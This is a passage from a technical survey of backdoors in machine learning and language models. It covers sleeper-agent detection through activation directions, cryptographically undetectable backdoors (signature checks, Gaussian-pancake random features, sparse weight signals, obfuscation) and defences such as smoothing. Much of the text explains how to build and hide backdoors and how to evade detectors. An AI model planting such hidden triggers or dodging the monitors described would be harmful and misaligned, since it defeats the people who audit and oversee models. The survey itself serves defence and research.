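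Knowing one trigger may help against others. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also set off backdoors in language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) warns that a defence can disable the known trigger while other triggers still activate the backdoor, and uses the direction d to describe what remains. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores whether training a model out of one backdoor could also remove backdoors whose triggers the defender has never seen. This might work if removing either backdoor changes the model's activations in much the same way.

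A direction can identify triggered prompts without controlling the model's response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation vector down into a few active features. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but removing the features that detect the trigger did not necessarily stop the switch. Removing other features, further along the path from trigger to response, did suppress it.

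For detection, that may not matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which MacDiarmid and colleagues computed a single direction in a sleeper agent's activations and used it to recognise prompts that would set off the harmful behaviour. They computed it from examples that contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* puts the detector's AUC above 0.99. This is the closest parallel in language models to FeatureRE, since the defender finds what triggered inputs have in common without having any. It also has the same weakness, because an attacker who knows which direction the defender measures can train the backdoor to avoid it. The sleeper agents came from a controlled experiment, and nobody had trained them to evade this detector.

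## Backdoors with cryptographic guarantees

An input-aware trigger escapes particular detectors, but a better detector may still find it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors escape every detector that runs in a feasible time, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. One of their backdoors uses a different trigger for each input, while two others add the same secret vector to every input.

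"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, keeps the key, and charges applicants for small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if a bank that can only submit inputs and see outputs can't tell the model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if the bank can't tell even when it has all the weights. Like the guarantee for undetectable watermarks, both definitions rule out detection only by efficient algorithms, and neither covers what people learn from watching the backdoor in use.

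### A changing trigger that still leaks

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a deliberately weak version. The company divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The trigger is present if every group whose bit is 1 has an odd number of non-negative coordinates and every group whose bit is 0 has an even number. An arbitrary input passes the test with probability 2⁻ⁿ. To activate the backdoor, the company flips the sign of one coordinate in each group that fails, and uses one more coordinate to set the answer it wants.

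The change depends on the input, since about half the groups need no flip. If positive and negative values are equally common, the flips also average to zero. But someone who knows the groups can read all n secret bits from a single backdoored input by counting. Even without knowing the groups, an attacker can exploit the n linear equations modulo 2 that all backdoored inputs satisfy. If the signs otherwise vary freely, slightly more backdoored examples than the input has coordinates should be enough to find these equations by elimination.

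### Signing the input

The stronger version replaces the parity test with a digital signature. The holder of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice.

The model splits its input into three parts: the main content w, one bit y for the desired answer, and n bits σ reserved for a signature. To activate the backdoor, the company

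1. leaves w as it is,
2. sets y to the answer it wants,
3. signs w and y together and writes the signature into σ.

The model contains the verification key. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer that y specifies, and otherwise it answers as the original classifier would. At most n + 1 bits of the input change. With a 512-bit signature, these could be the lowest bits of 513 pixels, so no pixel would change by more than one grey level.

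Anyone who found an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ would have forged a signature. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable. The construction works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. However, someone with the weights may notice the verification step, and could then use the verification key to pick out backdoored inputs from past records. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build the step as a four-layer network that looks fairly natural, but they can't prove that the step is hidden.

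Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that anyone can rebuild a network as three parallel copies with a majority vote. Changing any single weight then does not affect the output, so the gradient with respect to the weights is zero and gradient descent does not change the network.

### Non-replicability

An observer might collect many backdoored inputs and try to make her own. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if this collection gives her practically no help. They compare two attackers. Both have the model, but only the first can also submit inputs of her choice and receive the backdoored versions. Each must produce two inputs that are close together and get different answers, and the first may not reuse a backdoored input that she received. The condition is

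Pr[first attacker succeeds] − Pr[second attacker succeeds] ≤ n⁻ω⁽¹⁾

where the right-hand side shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n.

This guarantee is much stronger than resistance to averaging. The first attacker can choose each input after seeing the previous results, and she has every original, so she is better placed than any of the watermark attackers in the earlier table. She can also run any efficient calculation, including clustering or solving equations. She succeeds if she produces a single new backdoored input, even without recovering the key.

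An average might still show her where the signature sits, or that y always encodes a request for approval. Anyone who has the model can already learn these facts, and they don't help her sign a new application. The definition does allow her to resubmit an old backdoored input. It also allows for ordinary adversarial examples, which both attackers may be able to find.

### One secret vector for every input

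The white-box constructions hide the backdoor in the random numbers used for training. The first uses random Fourier features, an older technique in which a network computes many cosines with random weights and learns only how to combine them:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws each vector gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution. The malicious company draws it from a distribution that looks the same, except that gᵢ · k is always close to a half-integer such as 1.5 or 2.5, for a secret vector k. The activation is

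x′ = x + k

Adding k shifts the angle of each cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses its sign. If gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, for instance, the cosine is 0.81. Adding 2.5 gives 2.6, whose cosine is −0.81. All the terms change sign, so the answer does too. (The proof assumes that no input lies too close to the boundary between the two answers.)

Along the direction of k, the vectors gᵢ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Distinguishing it from an ordinary Gaussian is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that are also the basis of post-quantum cryptography. The company can otherwise follow the training procedure exactly, even on data the bank supplies. The bank could prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers as well.

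The second construction averages features of the form max(0, gᵢ · x) and compares the average with a threshold. The company gives the weights slightly more variance along a secret direction s, and activates the backdoor by changing the input x to x + λs, which can only push the answer upward. The backdoor is undetectable if the planted clique problem, detecting a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network, is as hard as assumed.

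The key may not give its holder much advantage here, because the average feature grows with the length of the input, and anyone can increase that length by scaling x up. According to the formulas, for inputs of length 1, adding λs raises the average feature more than moving x the same distance by scaling only if λ times the extra variance is greater than 2. However, adding λs changes far fewer coordinates than scaling does.

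### What using the key gives away

Both constructions add the same vector k to every input. An applicant who buys a modified application also has the original, so she can subtract the original to get k and sell the service herself. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoor is "highly replicable" after a single backdoored input. If the backdoor were based on signatures, she would have only a signature for her own application, which she could not sell to others.

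If the bank obtains a pair, it can also detect the backdoor in the model by checking whether gᵢ · k is close to a half-integer for every i. The white-box guarantee therefore holds only against someone who has the model but no record of the key in use.

An observer who doesn't have the original inputs can estimate the key by averaging many backdoored inputs and subtracting the mean of ordinary ones. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) uses inputs with 64 coordinates and a key of length 6.3 spread over ten of them, so a typical non-zero entry is about 2. Suppose ordinary inputs have a known mean and a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. After 1,000 backdoored inputs, the estimate of each entry is off by about 0.03, accurate enough to show which coordinates carry the key. The total error over those ten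 coordinates is about 0.1. If the observer also has the model, she can multiply her estimate by each gᵢ, round the result to the nearest half-integer, and solve the resulting equations for k almost exactly.

This assumes she knows which inputs are backdoored. If they make up one in a hundred of the bank's applications, the mean of all applications moves by only about 0.02 in the affected coordinates, and a normal change in the bank's customers could easily hide that. Collins and colleagues suggest that a recurring offset could show up in stored inputs, but they did not test this.

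The paper does show that ordinary Python libraries are enough to build the backdoor. At the stricter setting, the real key changed the answer on 99.8% to 99.9% of inputs, and six statistical tests detected no difference from a clean model. The paper does not claim that the hardness assumption holds at such small sizes, and standard tests give little indication of how well a search designed for this structure would work.

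A random fake key changed the answer about half the time. If repeated tries are roughly independent, someone without the key could change about 97% of answers within five tries, as long as she can see the results. The key's holder is certain to succeed on the first. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make the related criticism that, in the 2022 construction, people without the key can efficiently outperform its holder.

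### Larger networks and language models

Bogdanov and colleagues address this with a different kind of backdoor. Their networks take whole numbers as input and begin with a fixed random layer that compresses them, followed by layers that can't greatly shrink or stretch distances. The trainer hides a vector z in the first layer so that x and x + z receive almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find pairs with outputs that close. The backdoored and honest models are also statistically close, so even a detector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling them apart. But z is again the same for every input, so anyone who sees one such pair can find z by subtracting one input from the other.

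*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. The attacker adds a sparse signal to some of the weights and hides it under random noise. Detecting the signal is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of finding a direction of slightly higher variance that involves only a few coordinates. The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy version of the original, so it doesn't cover a defender who has the original weights.

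The trigger is a fixed pattern Δ, the kind Neural Cleanse looks for, but Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and a third detector did only slightly better than chance on average. A trigger can therefore be the same for every image and still be hard to find by examining the model. Averaging triggered images could reveal Δ, because they all contain it.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) achieves both guarantees. It assumes that honest companies also obfuscate their networks before releasing them, using indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method that preserves a program's behaviour but makes its code unintelligible. A signature check can then be hidden inside the obfuscated code. Indistinguishability obfuscation is far too slow for practical use, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider the scheme's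 honest models contrived.

| Construction | Who can't detect it from the model | Do backdoored inputs reveal the key? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check in any classifier | People who can only query it | No |
| Random Fourier or ReLU features | People with all the weights | Yes |
| Compressing first layer | People with all the weights and unlimited computing power, apart from a small advantage | Yes |
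| Sparse signal in a pre-trained classifier | People with all the weights but not the original's | Yes |
| Signature check in an obfuscated network | People with all the weights | No |

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues combine their construction with steganography, because text has no lowest bits to overwrite. This part is also purely theoretical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a different approach that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. No efficient attacker can trigger such a backdoor without the key, even with full access to the weights, but it isn't fully white-box undetectable.

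### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can try to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proposed running the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averaging the outputs. They proved that for any model, even a maliciously built one, if outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, moving the input by a distance r changes the average by at most about 3.8 r/σ.

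Adding noise reduces accuracy. To keep the effect of a key of length 6.3 below 0.5, σ must be about 49 according to the theorem, or about 10 according to a tighter calculation. If ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of 1, that much noise obscures them. An attacker who knows σ can also plan for larger changes.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out another weakness of smoothing. An attacker targeting one input can corrupt the model's answers in the whole area around it, so averaging over nearby points returns the corrupted answer. Their defense instead queries the model at random points elsewhere.

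One illustration of the idea is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong results for a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 58 modulo 100, we pick a random number, say 81, and use the program to compute 37 + 81 = 18, 58 − 81 = 77, and 18 + 77 = 95. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many random numbers gives the right answer.

A similar method works for a model whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. The defender chooses random points that are related to the input, each of which looks like an ordinary input on its own, and combines the model's answers at those points. A model that is accurate on average will be right about most of them. The defender never submits the backdoored input itself, so it doesn't matter whether the trigger is a signature or a fixed vector.

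The method requires some knowledge of the function that gives the correct answers. Besides linear functions, the 2024 paper covers polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. It also shows that no such method can work for every distribution of data. Nobody has shown that the correct answers for photographs or language have a comparable structure, and the paper describes its results as preliminary evidence for real models.

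### Could a signature serve as a trapdoor?

A signature backdoor would be of little use to a classifier's owner as a trap, even though an attacker could not learn to imitate it by averaging. An efficient attack would have to forge a signature to end in the trap, so practically none will.

Gradients don't lead the attacker to a valid signature either. The signature check rejects an ordinary input and everything close to it, so its output stays constant and contributes nothing to the gradient. The attacker therefore follows the original classifier's gradient and misses the backdoor, as in Zhang and colleagues' counterexample to trapdoors. Replacing the check with a smooth approximation would give her a gradient, but she still couldn't use it to find a valid signature efficiently.

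The same problem arises with fixed-vector backdoors. White-box undetectability implies that attacks on the random-feature model don't regularly end near x + k. If they did, anyone could detect the backdoor by attacking a few inputs and comparing the changes.

Proving ownership of a model is a more promising use, because nobody else has to find the backdoor. According to Choudhary and colleagues, Ngo and colleagues have connected signature backdoors with watermarking and the protection of intellectual property. An owner could sign a fresh input for each challenge, so earlier demonstrations would not help an impostor. In the scheme of Bogdanov and colleagues, the owner can prove ownership only once, because doing so reveals the fixed vector z. They suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let her prove repeatedly that she knows such a vector without revealing it.
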